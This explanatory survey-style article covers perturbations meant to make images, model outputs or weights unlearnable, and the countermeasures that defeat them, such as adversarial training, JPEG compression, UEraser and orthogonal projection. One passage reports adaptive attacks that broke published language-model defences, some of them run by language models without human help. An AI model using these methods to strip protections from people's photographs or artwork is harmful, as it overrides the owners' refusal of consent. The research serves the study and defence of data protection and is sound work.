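# The track record of perturbations meant to stop models from learning

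## What are these protections, and what counts as a failure?

Protections against learning are changes made to data, to a model's answers or to a model's weights so that another party gets little from training on them. The idea took its present form in 2020, when researchers released a program that altered photographs so that face-recognition systems would learn the wrong features for a person. Early in 2021, another group showed that faint noise could make a whole collection of pictures nearly useless for training. Researchers have since tried similar changes on paintings, web images, chatbot answers and the models themselves. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such protections for images, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the protections are appealing because owners control a picture only until they release it, and lawsuits and regulation respond only after misuse.

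### Learning, test accuracy and perturbations

The simplest case is a program that sorts pictures into categories. It learns from labelled examples, say 50,000 small photographs, each marked "cat", "truck" or one of eight other names. The program is a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts a label for each picture, and a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. The training procedure then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction to lower the loss. After many passes through the pictures, the network's predictions on them are nearly all correct.

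The usual measure of how well a model has learned is test accuracy, the share of pictures held back from training that the finished model labels correctly. High accuracy on the training pictures is weak evidence that it has learned anything useful, because a network can memorise them. With ten equally common kinds of picture, random guessing gives a test accuracy of 10%. Most protections for labelled pictures are meant to lower test accuracy towards that level, usually by adding a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts the label in the training set but is missing from the pictures the model is given later.

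A perturbation is a change made to a picture to stop models from learning from it. If *x* is the original picture, the released one is *x* + *δ*, and the usual rule is that no entry of *δ* may exceed 8/255. Computers store the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so each number may move by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. The rule limits each change but not the total, so the noise can cover the entire picture. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) took the limit from earlier work, which considered changes of this size invisible. The limit is a convention, and someone who wants less visible noise can choose a lower one, as *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) points out for photographs of faces.

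A protector rarely knows which network the other side will train, so they usually design the perturbation on a network of their own, called a surrogate model, and hope the effect carries over. Huang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, as the surrogate and perturbed every training picture in CIFAR-10, a common test collection with ten kinds of object. They then trained four different networks on the perturbed pictures. ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 20%, two others came within about a point of that, and the oldest design, VGG-11, reached 29%. With clean training data, the four had reached between 91% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues stress that protection depends heavily on the effect carrying over. Someone attacking a model can often study the target, but a person posting a photograph cannot inspect the service that will process it.

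### Who protects what, and from whom

The protector is whoever alters the material, and the trainer is whoever trains a model on it without the protector's consent.

| Material | Protector | Trainer | What the protector wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled image sets | Whoever releases the pictures | Anyone who trains a classifier on them | Low test accuracy on clean pictures |
| Faces | A person posting photographs | A firm building a face-recognition system | The system misidentifies the person in new, unaltered photographs |
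| Artistic style | An artist posting work | Someone adapting an image generator to imitate it | The generator produces some other style |
| Web content | Artists and site owners | A company scraping the web for training data | Scraped data harms the model, or costs too much to clean |
| A model's outputs | A company selling access to the model | A rival training its own model on the answers | The copy learns less than it otherwise would |
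| A model's weights | A developer publishing the model | Anyone who trains the published model further | The model does not gain an unwanted capability |

The last two rows differ from the rest. In distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, the protector may be a large company and the trainer a small one. With published weights, the trainer already has the model, usually with permission to use it, and the protector objects only to certain kinds of further training. The protector therefore alters the model rather than the data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists resistance to harmful distillation and to harmful tampering with open weights as research problems, and reports major limitations in current techniques against tampering.

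Papers use "attacker" and "defender" for either party, so a claim that a defence is robust can be good or bad news for the person who posted the picture. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, call the person posting photographs the attacker and the face-recognition firm the defender, which they acknowledge is odd. They follow the vocabulary of data poisoning, the study of how corrupted training data damages models. Huang and colleagues call the person posting the defender. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, also treat the perturbation as defence and any attempt to learn from the data as attack, and they list "availability attacks", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" as other names for the same pictures. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*,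 write "protector" and "adversary", yet call the adversary's countermeasures "defenses".

### Two neighbouring aims

Perturbations meant to prevent learning are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong answer. An adversarial example takes effect when the model is used and leaves its weights unchanged, as when someone wears specially printed glasses to confuse a face-recognition camera. Preventing learning means interfering with training, for example by altering holiday photographs so that a firm's next model learns the wrong face. A single portrait may need both kinds of protection, since someone could edit it with an existing model and someone could later train a generator on it.

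The techniques overlap with those used to fool finished models, though the aims differ. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* trained a face recogniser on images with the kind of perturbations that fool finished models, and accuracy on the protected people fell to 8%, half the accuracy under Huang and colleagues' method. However, someone fooling a finished model responds to a system that already exists, whereas someone protecting data has to act before the trainer does.

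The other related approach is to detect learning after it has happened. An owner can make small changes to a set of pictures that leave a statistical trace in any model trained on them, then test a suspect model for that trace. The method depends on the model learning from the pictures as usual. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by what counts as success. A preventive perturbation succeeds when the unwanted system fails, whereas a mark succeeds when a designated checker recognises it. A mark can therefore succeed on a model that has learned everything the owner hoped to keep from it.

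*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these protections from two other related techniques. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model after training. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears but leaves its ordinary accuracy intact, so it doesn't stop a trainer from benefiting from the data.

### Three tests of rising severity

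In the mildest test, the trainer takes the protected data, trains a standard network in the standard way, and measures the result. The drop to 20% on CIFAR-10 came from a test like this. A drop like that shows that the perturbation works under the conditions its designer had in mind.

The next test involves an oblivious trainer, who doesn't know about the protection and uses whatever model or method is current. In Wang and colleagues' version, the trainer started with a network that had already learned from a large collection of other pictures, froze some of its layers and trained the rest on protected CIFAR-10 data. This is common practice because it is cheaper than training from scratch. On data protected with Huang and colleagues' noise, training from scratch gave 18% test accuracy, while all ten ways of freezing layers gave at least 42%. Freezing the two earliest blocks gave 65%, compared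 with 91% on clean data, so the protection still reduced accuracy. With another method, which builds its noise from repeating local patterns, accuracy rose from 14% to 79% when the trainer froze the two earliest blocks but stayed low, at 12%, when the trainer froze the two latest. The protection's success therefore depended on whether the trainer froze layers and which ones, which the protector could not observe.

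The hardest test assumes an adaptive trainer, who knows or suspects that a protection is in use and changes the data processing or training to defeat it. The trainer might run the protector's public tool on pictures they already have, compare the results with the originals, and train a model to ignore the difference. They might also try purification, which means processing the protected pictures to remove the perturbation before training.

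The same protection can seem much more effective in one test than in another. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes WaveGuard, a perturbation meant to stop a rival's image generator from learning a style from protected samples. On a measure of style similarity, the rival's model scored 0.859 without protection and 0.613 with it. JPEG compression, which a trainer unaware of the protection might apply just to save space, raised the score to 0.760. Purification with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step, raised it to 0.825, undoing about 86% of the drop. That purifier was a general tool from earlier work, so a trainer who studied WaveGuard itself might undo more of the drop.

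### Why the adaptive test decides

Computer security has long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. Machine learning researchers came to the same assumption after repeated failures on a related problem, defending trained classifiers against adversarial examples. In that setting, the model's owner publishes a defence, and an attacker looks for small perturbations that still fool the model.

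*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had argued that each would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The paper's attacks defeated six completely and a seventh partially.

All seven defences had the same weakness. The standard attack computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each pixel, and changes the picture step by step to raise the loss. These defences disrupted that calculation. Some inserted an operation with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some made the computation so deep that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. The attack then failed, so the model looked strong even though it was about as easy to fool as before. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each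 pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, and on its own it kept 50% accuracy under its designers' attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when running the model, used a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient, and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over the random choices cut that model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that survived had both trained their models on adversarial examples.

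Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences. Many designers had reused an attack built against an older defence without considering what the new one changed. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and needed no new techniques. A designer's own report of an adaptive test is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, since the designer has a strong incentive to stop testing once the defence appears to hold.

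Adaptive attacks have continued to break published defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that they had bypassed more than fifty, and predicts that the cost of running language models will discourage outsiders from testing language-model defences in the same way. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke twelve recent language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Adapting attacks may also be getting easier. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) held that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but in *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models attack real published defences with no human help, and the models broke between 13% and 21% of them. The best models are now well ahead of those tested, so the share is probably higher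 today.

This history may carry over only partly to protections against learning. An attacker on a finished model needs only one wrong answer, whereas a trainer has to recover the usefulness of a whole body of data, which could be harder, and many trainers will never try. But Athalye and colleagues note that one successful method is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no method can succeed. Protectors face the same imbalance and cannot revise what they have already released. This matters little if the trainer is indifferent, but it favours a determined one. Zhang and colleagues find that protection claims most often fail against informed opponents, and that adaptive evaluation is still "the exception" in the work they survey.

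A protection lasts if the released material resists learning for as long as it is worth learning from, even against trainers who know how the protection works and use models built after its release. It fails once a trainer can get most of what the unprotected material would have provided, using no more money or effort than they would accept. This counts as a failure even if the trainer's purpose is one the protector did not expect. Ye and colleagues, for example, found that pictures perturbed to spoil classification still worked well for training a model to divide a scene into regions. How long a protection must last depends on the material. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a system trained on photographs of someone aged 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30, so the cloaking on a photograph must work for at least ten years. Published weights may need protection for much less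 time, because few people will retrain an old model once a better one is free to download.

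## How does a small perturbation make a picture useless for training?

An unlearnable example is a training picture that someone has perturbed so that a model trained on it does badly on ordinary pictures. Ideally, the protector would choose the noise that maximizes the trained model's loss on clean test pictures. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* explains that nobody computes this noise directly because each adjustment would mean working back through an entire training run. Protectors instead optimize an easier objective in the hope of getting the same result.

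### Error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues chose an aim that looks backwards at first, which was to make the training pictures easier. A network learns from its errors, and as the loss on a picture approaches zero, so does the gradient that adjusts the weights. If noise brings the loss close to zero early on, training hardly changes the weights in response to that picture, and the network learns little from what it shows. They expressed this as one minimisation inside another, the min-min objective:

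min over *θ* of the average over all *i* of [ min over *δ*ᵢ of *L*( *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ ) ], with no entry of *δ*ᵢ larger than 8/255

Here *x*ᵢ is a picture, *y*ᵢ its label, *δ*ᵢ its noise, *f* the surrogate model with weights *θ*, and *L* the loss. The inner minimisation adjusts the noise and the outer one adjusts the weights, so both push the same loss down. The procedure alternates between them. For CIFAR-10, with separate noise for each picture, it goes as follows:

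1. Take an untrained ResNet-18 as the surrogate.
2. Train it for ten steps on the pictures with their current noise.
3. Hold the weights fixed and go through all the pictures. For each one, compute how the loss changes with every pixel value, and move each value by a tenth of the limit in the direction that lowers the loss. Do this 20 times, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit.
4. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed pictures. If it is 1% or more, return to step 2 and keep the noise made so far.

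The surrogate trains for only ten steps between rounds, so the noise can remove most of the loss before the network has learned much about cats or trucks. Huang and colleagues note that the method depends on keeping this training short. Making the noise takes about 60% of the computing time needed to train a model on the same data.

### One pattern per class or one per picture

The procedure above produces sample-wise noise, which differs from picture to picture. Class-wise noise uses a single pattern for each class, so all cat pictures share one pattern and all truck pictures share another. Huang and colleagues made each class's pattern by adjusting it slightly, one picture at a time. They needed only a fifth of the training pictures to make the patterns, and the computation required fell to about 10% of that for a training run.

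Class-wise noise, which is the same for every picture in a class, needs almost no design, because a pattern that appears on every cat picture and no others predicts the label "cat" perfectly. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) report that random noise drawn separately for each picture leaves test accuracy at about 90%, while random noise repeated across each class cuts it to about 10%.

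The repetition also makes the pattern easy to find by averaging the pictures in a class. Yu, Zhang and colleagues add in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) that one leak could let a trainer remove the noise from the whole class. Sample-wise noise gives each picture a different pattern, which avoids both problems but makes it less obvious why the noise works.

### Three other ways to make the noise

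*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* used error-maximizing noise, which raises the loss of a surrogate network already trained on clean pictures. The surrogate's weights stay fixed while 250 small steps adjust the noise on each picture. In one version, the protector pairs each class with a wrong one, so the noise might push the surrogate's prediction for every hen picture towards "ostrich" while the label remains "hen".

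A ResNet-18 trained on error-maximizing noise reached a test accuracy of 6%, which is worse than guessing. A network can only score below chance if it has learned something, and the researchers argue that this one learned real features with the wrong labels. When the noise added to a picture of a hen contains patterns that networks use to recognise ostriches, training on that picture resembles training on an ostrich labelled "hen". To test this, the researchers relabelled the perturbed pictures with the surrogate's wrong predictions. Models trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as models trained on clean pictures. Huang and colleagues found that sample-wise error-maximizing noise did not prevent learning, but they used 20 steps. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the difference to the number of steps.

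Autoregressive noise needs no surrogate. The protector fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers, then slides a three-by-three window across it. The first eight numbers in the window fix the ninth, which is their weighted sum:

*x*₉ = *β*₁*x*₈ + *β*₂*x*₇ + … + *β*₈*x*₁

Each class has its own weights *β*, with one set for each colour. Because the starting numbers are random, every picture gets different noise, but all the noise in a class follows the same rule. A filter made of the eight weights and a −1 gives exactly zero wherever the rule holds. Image networks slide small filters over a picture, so they can detect the rule easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network by hand that sorts the noise by class perfectly. The same ten sets of rules cut test accuracy below 12% on three image collections.

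*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the pictures instead of adding noise. Each class gets a secret filter, a small grid in which one randomly chosen entry is 1 and the rest are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood, and the network learns to recognise the blur. Processing CIFAR-10 takes 11 seconds. However, the blur changes pixels by more than the usual limit of 8/255. When Liu and colleagues kept it within that limit, a network trained in the ordinary way reached 87% accuracy. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) found that sharpening and frequency filtering undo much of the full-strength blur's effect.

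These are the test accuracies that the designers first reported for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with no attempt to remove the protection:

| Method | Reported by | What varies | Clean training data | Protected training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | Huang and colleagues | Noise, by picture | 94.8% | 19.9% |
| Error-minimizing | Huang and colleagues | Noise, by class | 95.0% | 16.4% |
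| Error-maximizing | *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* | Noise, by picture | 94.6% | 6.3% |
| Autoregressive | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Noise, by picture, under a class rule | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| CUDA | Sadasivan and colleagues | Blur, by class | 94.7% | 18.5% |

Zhu, Miao and colleagues later ran three of these methods in their own set-up (*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, 2026) and got 24% for error-minimizing noise, 11% for error-maximizing noise and 17% for autoregressive noise. The protections still worked under ordinary training, though a little less well than their designers had reported.

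### The shortcut account

Surprisingly, noise made to lower the loss and noise made to raise it do similar damage. Yu and colleagues looked for something the methods had in common. They labelled each piece of noise with its picture's class and trained a linear model to classify the noise alone. A linear model scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values and picks the class with the highest score. This is too crude for recognising objects, and on clean CIFAR-10 pictures the model fitted only 50% of the training labels. It fitted 100% on the noise from four of the five attacks they tried, and 91.5% on the noise from the fifth, an error-maximizing attack. The noise therefore had a simple pattern for each class, even when it differed on every picture.

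Yu and colleagues concluded that image classifiers trained on protected pictures use the noise as a shortcut. Classifiers were already known to take shortcuts that occur naturally in pictures, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, and to fail when the grass is gone.

The researchers then made linearly separable noise to see whether it would do the same damage. They scattered random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, enlarged each coordinate into an eight-by-eight patch of pixels, and made the result faint. Generating the noise took under three seconds, and training on pictures with it added cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%. Without the patches, accuracy stayed high, because the finer noise did not survive the random cropping and flipping that are routine in training. A linear pattern therefore seems to be enough to prevent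 learning only if it survives ordinary training practice.

If a linear model fits a collection of pictures too well, that may also reveal that the pictures are protected. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) uses this as a test.

### A worked example with two features

A faint signal can dominate a visible one if it is more consistent. Suppose there are two equally common classes and each picture consists of two independent numbers. The first is a true feature, with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other and a standard deviation of 2, so the classes overlap heavily. The protector adds a second feature, with a mean of +0.5 or −0.5 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second feature differs less between the classes on average, but it also varies far less within each class.

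A linear discriminant, the best linear rule for bell-shaped data like this, weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The true feature gets a weight of 1/2² = 0.25, and the added one gets 0.5/0.05² = 200. The model adds the two weighted features and chooses the class by the sign of the sum.

On clean pictures, the added feature is noise centered on zero, with the same standard deviation as before. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(*m*/*s*), where *m* is the average score in the positive class, *s* is the standard deviation of the score, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The true feature contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the standard deviation and the added feature contributes 200 × 0.05 = 10, so *s* = √(0.5² + 10²) ≈ 10.01.

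| Training data | Test data | *m* | *s* | *m*/*s* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | 100.25 | 10.01 | 10.01 | About 100% |
| Protected | Clean | 0.25 | 10.01 | 0.025 | About 51% |
| Protected, second feature deleted | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 69% |

Deleting the second feature before training restores the score to 69%, the most that the true feature allows. The true feature's weight is 0.25 in every row, so the model trained on protected data has learned that feature correctly, but random variation in the second feature outweighs its effect. If the second feature were exactly zero in every clean picture, the model would score 69% without any repair.

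### Noise from a linear classifier alone

If a linear pattern is enough to make pictures useless for training, a protector shouldn't need a deep network to design it. Liu and colleagues used only a linear classifier, which they trained on the clean pictures. They then fixed its weights and adjusted the noise to make the classifier predict the label from the noise alone and assign about equal probability to all classes when given the picture minus the noise. They released the picture with the noise subtracted, so its content gives a linear model little information about the class, while the noise still marks it.

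On CIFAR-10, this noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8%. It took about 40 seconds to make, compared with 1,650 seconds for error-minimizing noise. Liu and colleagues then took noise from randomly chosen training pictures and added it to clean test pictures. The trained network predicted the label associated with the noise 96% of the time, whatever the picture showed.

They also propose that unlearnable examples in general work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. To estimate linearity, they used a one-step adversarial attack, which is most effective on nearly linear models. When half the training data was perturbed, a pixel change of 1/255 lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points more than it did for networks trained only on clean data. This held for all eight methods they tried. The evidence is indirect, since a network can be easy to fool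 for other reasons.

### Where the linear account falls short

Autoregressive noise is the clearest counterexample. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the linear test and could fit only 40% of its labels, compared with 54% for the clean pictures. Yet the noise prevents learning about as well as the other perturbations do. It is still simple for a network that slides filters over a picture, so the shortcut account holds if "simple" means simple for the network being trained.

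A network doesn't always rely on a linear pattern in the noise, even when there is one. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) extends the min-min objective so that the noise still works when the model is trained on adversarial examples. A linear model can classify this noise almost perfectly. But when Liu and colleagues added the noise to other pictures, the network predicted the label associated with the noise only 18% of the time. Perhaps the network had learned something about how the noise and the picture combine.

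The 2023 study also tested whether networks trained on protected pictures learn only the shortcut. The researchers froze each network except for its last layer, which turns features into a decision, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean pictures. An untrained network reached 36% accuracy this way, compared with 70% for networks trained on error-maximizing noise and 59% for those trained on autoregressive noise. The networks trained on these two kinds of noise had learned useful features that their original last layers didn't use, much as in the two-feature example. Networks trained on sample-wise error-minimizing noise reached only 40%, which fits Huang and colleagues' idea that this noise leaves little to learn.

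Timing may explain part of the difference. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) argues that noise does more harm the sooner a network learns it, and finds that error-maximizing noise is less effective if training stops early. With autoregressive noise, the 2023 study found that the network's features were most useful during the first passes through the data, before the noise dominated training.

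Zhu and colleagues object that a linear shortcut should mislead simple models most, as the two-feature example also suggests, but deep networks lose more accuracy. In their tests, a two-layer network trained on error-maximizing noise scored 56%, the same as with clean data, while ResNet-18 fell to 11%. They attribute the damage to a loss of mutual information between the features a network computes from a clean picture and those it computes from the protected version, meaning that each set of features reveals less about the other. Across methods, larger falls in mutual information tended to go with larger falls in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78).

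A correlation like this could arise because a badly trained network computes poor features. Zhu and colleagues have some stronger evidence: when they added a penalty on mutual information while designing error-minimizing noise, accuracy dropped from 24% to 16%. Their own method, which indirectly reduces mutual information by making the features within each class more alike, lowered it to 10%.

Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the largest change in training loss that a small change to each layer's weights could cause. In networks trained on most kinds of protected data, this value was low and fell further as training went on. The loss was therefore flat around the networks' current weights, so further training steps achieved little. In a toy model with one linear layer, training first approached a good solution and then drifted away from it.

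Targeted error-maximizing noise did not flatten the loss landscape, even though it is among the most damaging methods. Ye and colleagues respond that this noise is ordinary poisoning and doesn't make data truly unlearnable. The distinction is reasonable, but it means flatness cannot explain low test accuracy in general. Flatness may also be a result of the shortcut, because once the noise has brought the loss near zero, the loss can't fall much further. The shortcut account better explains Ye and colleagues' finding that protected pictures remained useful for dividing scenes into regions, since noise that predicts "cat" doesn't help with that task.

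### When only some pictures carry the noise

All of these accuracies come from perturbing every training picture. When Huang and colleagues perturbed only 80% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 still reached 87% accuracy, against 84% when they trained it on the clean 20% alone. The perturbed pictures added almost nothing, but they didn't stop the model from learning from the clean ones.

Liu and colleagues explain this with gradients. They found that the average gradient from protected pictures is nearly at right angles to the average gradient from clean ones. If *α* is the protected share, *η* the step size and *g* the average gradient on clean pictures, one training step changes the loss on clean pictures by about −*η*(1 − *α*)‖*g*‖², so the protected pictures slow the learning but don't reverse it.

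When clean pictures are very scarce, adding protected ones can make a network less accurate. In the 2022 tests of autoregressive noise, a network trained on a clean 5% of CIFAR-10 scored 75%, and adding the protected 95% lowered this to 63%.

Someone who wants to protect only one class may not need to perturb the others. Yu and colleagues added their synthetic noise to the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. A face-recognition model trained on that collection identified those 50 in clean photographs 13.6% of the time, and everyone else more than 80% of the time.

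## What happened when trainers adapted to unlearnable examples?

The accuracies given so far come mainly from training a new network on protected pictures in the ordinary way. When other researchers tried to overcome the protection, they recovered most of the lost accuracy, at first with training methods that needed a lot of computation and later with steps as simple as saving each picture as a low-quality JPEG. Protectors then redesigned the noise, but the new versions mostly worked only against the countermeasures their designers had in mind. Nearly all of these tests use CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, which reaches 92% to 95% accuracy when trained on clean data.

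### Adversarial training and the reply to it

Adversarial training was the first countermeasure to work. Researchers had devised it to make trained models harder to fool. For each training picture, the trainer searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed picture. The search is limited to a radius, which is the most that any pixel value may change. If a change within the radius can cancel the shortcut, the shortcut no longer predicts the label reliably, and the network has to rely on the picture's content.

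In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) found that adversarial training raised the accuracy of models trained on pictures with error-minimizing noise from 21% to 85%. Adversarial training on clean pictures also gave 85%, so the noise no longer had any effect. This was still ten points below ordinary training on clean pictures, because adversarial training itself lowers accuracy.

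*Robust Unlearnable Examples* replied by building the trainer's search into the design of the noise. The protector now looks for noise *δ* that keeps the loss low even after the trainer has added the most harmful change *σ*:

min over *θ* of the average over all *i* of [ min over *δ*ᵢ of max over *σ*ᵢ of *L*( *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ ) ]

Later papers that follow its set-up give the trainer a radius of 4/255, half the limit on the noise. That trainer uses adversarial training but does not adjust it to the new noise. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reports what happens when the trainer varies the radius, with noise of up to 8/255 and no other alterations to the pictures:

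| Trainer's radius | Accuracy on error-minimizing noise | Accuracy on robust error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 10% | 25% |
| 2/255 | 10% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 70% | 46% |
| 6/255 | 77% | 77% |
| 8/255 | 72% | 72% |
| 16/255 | 62% | 53% |

The repair made a large difference at 4/255 and none at 6/255. Theory partly explains this pattern. Tao and colleagues had proved in 2021 that perturbations fail once the radius is at least as large as the noise. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* shows that if the noise can be four times the radius and the pictures have enough pixels, some class-wise noise stays linearly separable whatever the trainer changes within the radius. For noise of 8/255, this covers a radius of up to 2/255, where accuracy did stay below 30%. A protector could restore the ratio with stronger noise, but people would start to see it.

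How well adversarial training works also depends on the kind of change the protector makes. In Liu, Zhao and Larson's tests, it reached only 14% accuracy against one-pixel shortcut, which alters a single pixel in each picture by a large amount. The small changes that adversarial training spreads over the whole picture can't cancel one that large.

### Compression and harsher augmentation

Liu, Zhao and Larson's own countermeasure needs much less computation. They compared the noise from twelve methods and found that its texture depended on how long the protector had trained the surrogate. Networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, so a barely trained surrogate, as in error-minimizing noise, produces broad patches of different colours, while a fully trained one, as in error-maximizing noise, produces fine grain. When they generated noise from one surrogate at stages between 1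 and 60 passes through the data, the grain became finer as training went on.

Simple image processing counters each texture. Grayscale conversion removes differences between colours, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Grayscale raised accuracy from 21% to 93% for error-minimizing noise, but left it at 9% for error-maximizing noise. JPEG compression at a very low quality setting of 10 raised accuracy to 82% and 84%, respectively.

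The paper's headline average of 81.73% is for JPEG alone, over eleven of the twelve methods. It excludes TensorClog, an older method that hardly lowers accuracy at this noise level. A network trained on compressed clean pictures scores 85%, so compression removes most of the protection but lowers accuracy by about nine points even when there is no noise to remove. A trainer who can't tell which noise pattern was used can apply both operations, which gave accuracies between 70% and 83% on all twelve methods.

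Liu, Zhao and Larson also tested protectors who knew about the compression. When error-minimizing noise was designed to withstand grayscale conversion, grayscale no longer worked against it, but training on JPEG-compressed images still reached 77% accuracy. Designing the noise to withstand JPEG didn't help, as accuracy after compression was 83%. Designing it to withstand both weakened it so much that even training without compression reached 49%. They still expect that better-designed noise could withstand compression.

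Results on larger images were more mixed. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs, training on clean images gave 62% accuracy. JPEG compression raised accuracy to 50% on images with error-minimizing noise, but only to 18% on those with robust error-minimizing noise, where converting to grayscale raised it to 45%. Neither operation raised accuracy much above 31% on images with Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise.

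Trainers can also use augmentation, which takes little compute and alters training pictures at random, for instance by cropping or flipping them. The usual kinds do little against unlearnable examples. In *Learning the Unlearnable*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed a much harsher kind called UEraser. It distorts the brightness in cloudy patterns, shuffles the colour channels and applies a further transformation from a standard set. During the first 50 passes through the data, it makes five altered versions of each picture and trains on whichever has the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but it changes pixel values by far more than the few steps the protector planned for.

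UEraser raised accuracy on error-minimizing noise from 21% to 93%. A slower variant, which searched for the worst version of each image throughout all 300 training passes, reached 95.24%, matching ordinary training on clean data. The combination matters, since cloudy distortion alone gave 29% and the standard transformations alone gave 49%. When Qin and colleagues let the protector build all three alterations into the noise, UEraser still reached 91%.

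Other groups got lower figures for UEraser. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reports 47% on error-maximizing noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, measured 46% on autoregressive noise, where Qin and colleagues had reported 93%. Training time may explain part of the gap. Qin and colleagues say even their fastest version needs more than 150 passes to converge, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe training for 80.

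### Finding the shortcut and removing it

A trainer can also use the simplicity of the noise to detect it. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proposes training a linear model or a two-layer network on a suspect dataset and flagging the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The two-layer network reached 57% on clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on six kinds of protected data. The linear model was less reliable and missed robust error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

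A second test adds half the full brightness range to every pixel before training, then measures accuracy on held-out pictures from the same collection without the shift. With clean pictures, accuracy falls to between 42% and 49% because the shift ruins most of what a network can learn from them. With protected pictures, it stays above 97% because the noise survives the shift. The test still flagged collections in which only 60% of the pictures carried noise. Both tests judge a whole collection, so they can't pick out one person's protected photographs from a large scrape. But trainers can use them to decide whether a countermeasure is worthwhile, and skip it if their data is clean.

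The same paper offers a countermeasure that makes the protective noise hard for a small network to use. It combines strong cropping and colour changes with adversarial noise computed on a two-layer network. Computing the adversarial noise this way is over three times faster than computing it on ResNet-18. Accuracy rose to 88% on error-minimizing noise and 80% on autoregressive noise, but only to 61% on error-maximizing noise.

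Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed linear shortcuts more directly in 2023, with a method called orthogonal projection. The trainer fits a linear model to the protected pictures, which gives one direction in pixel space for each class, then subtracts each picture's components along those directions and trains a deep network on the result. The trainer needs no clean pictures and no knowledge of how the protector made the noise, but the method only works on linear noise. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, projection raised accuracy to 90% on Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise and 64% on error-minimizing noise. Accuracy stayed at 29% on autoregressive noise, which a linear model can't detect.

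In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) changed the training and left the images mostly unaltered. They found that test accuracy rises for the first few passes through the data, while the network learns from both the images' content and the noise, and then collapses. They also found that the early layers matter most. When they froze early layers taken from a cleanly trained network, the rest of the network learned much better from protected data than when they froze late ones.

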